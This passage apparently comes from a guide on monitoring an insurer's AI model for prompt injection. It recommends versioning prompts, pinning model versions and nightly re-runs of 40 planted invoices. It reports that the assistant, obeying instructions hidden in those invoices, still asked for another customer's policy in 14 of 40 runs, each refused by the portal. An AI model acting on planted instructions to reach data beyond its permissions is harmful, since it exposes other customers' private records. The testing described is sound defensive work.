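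These triggers work only if someone hears about the changes. The insurer can keep the system prompt and tool descriptions in the same version control system as the code, so that every edit is recorded. It can also ask the model supplier to provide a fixed version and give notice before withdrawing it.

A script can also run the same 40 planted invoices on the test copy every night. After the permission repair, the assistant still requested B's policy in 14 of 40 runs, and the portal refused each time. If that number jumped to 30 one night, the model or its instructions would almost certainly have changed, and the insurer should repeat the injection tests even if the supplier had announced no change.
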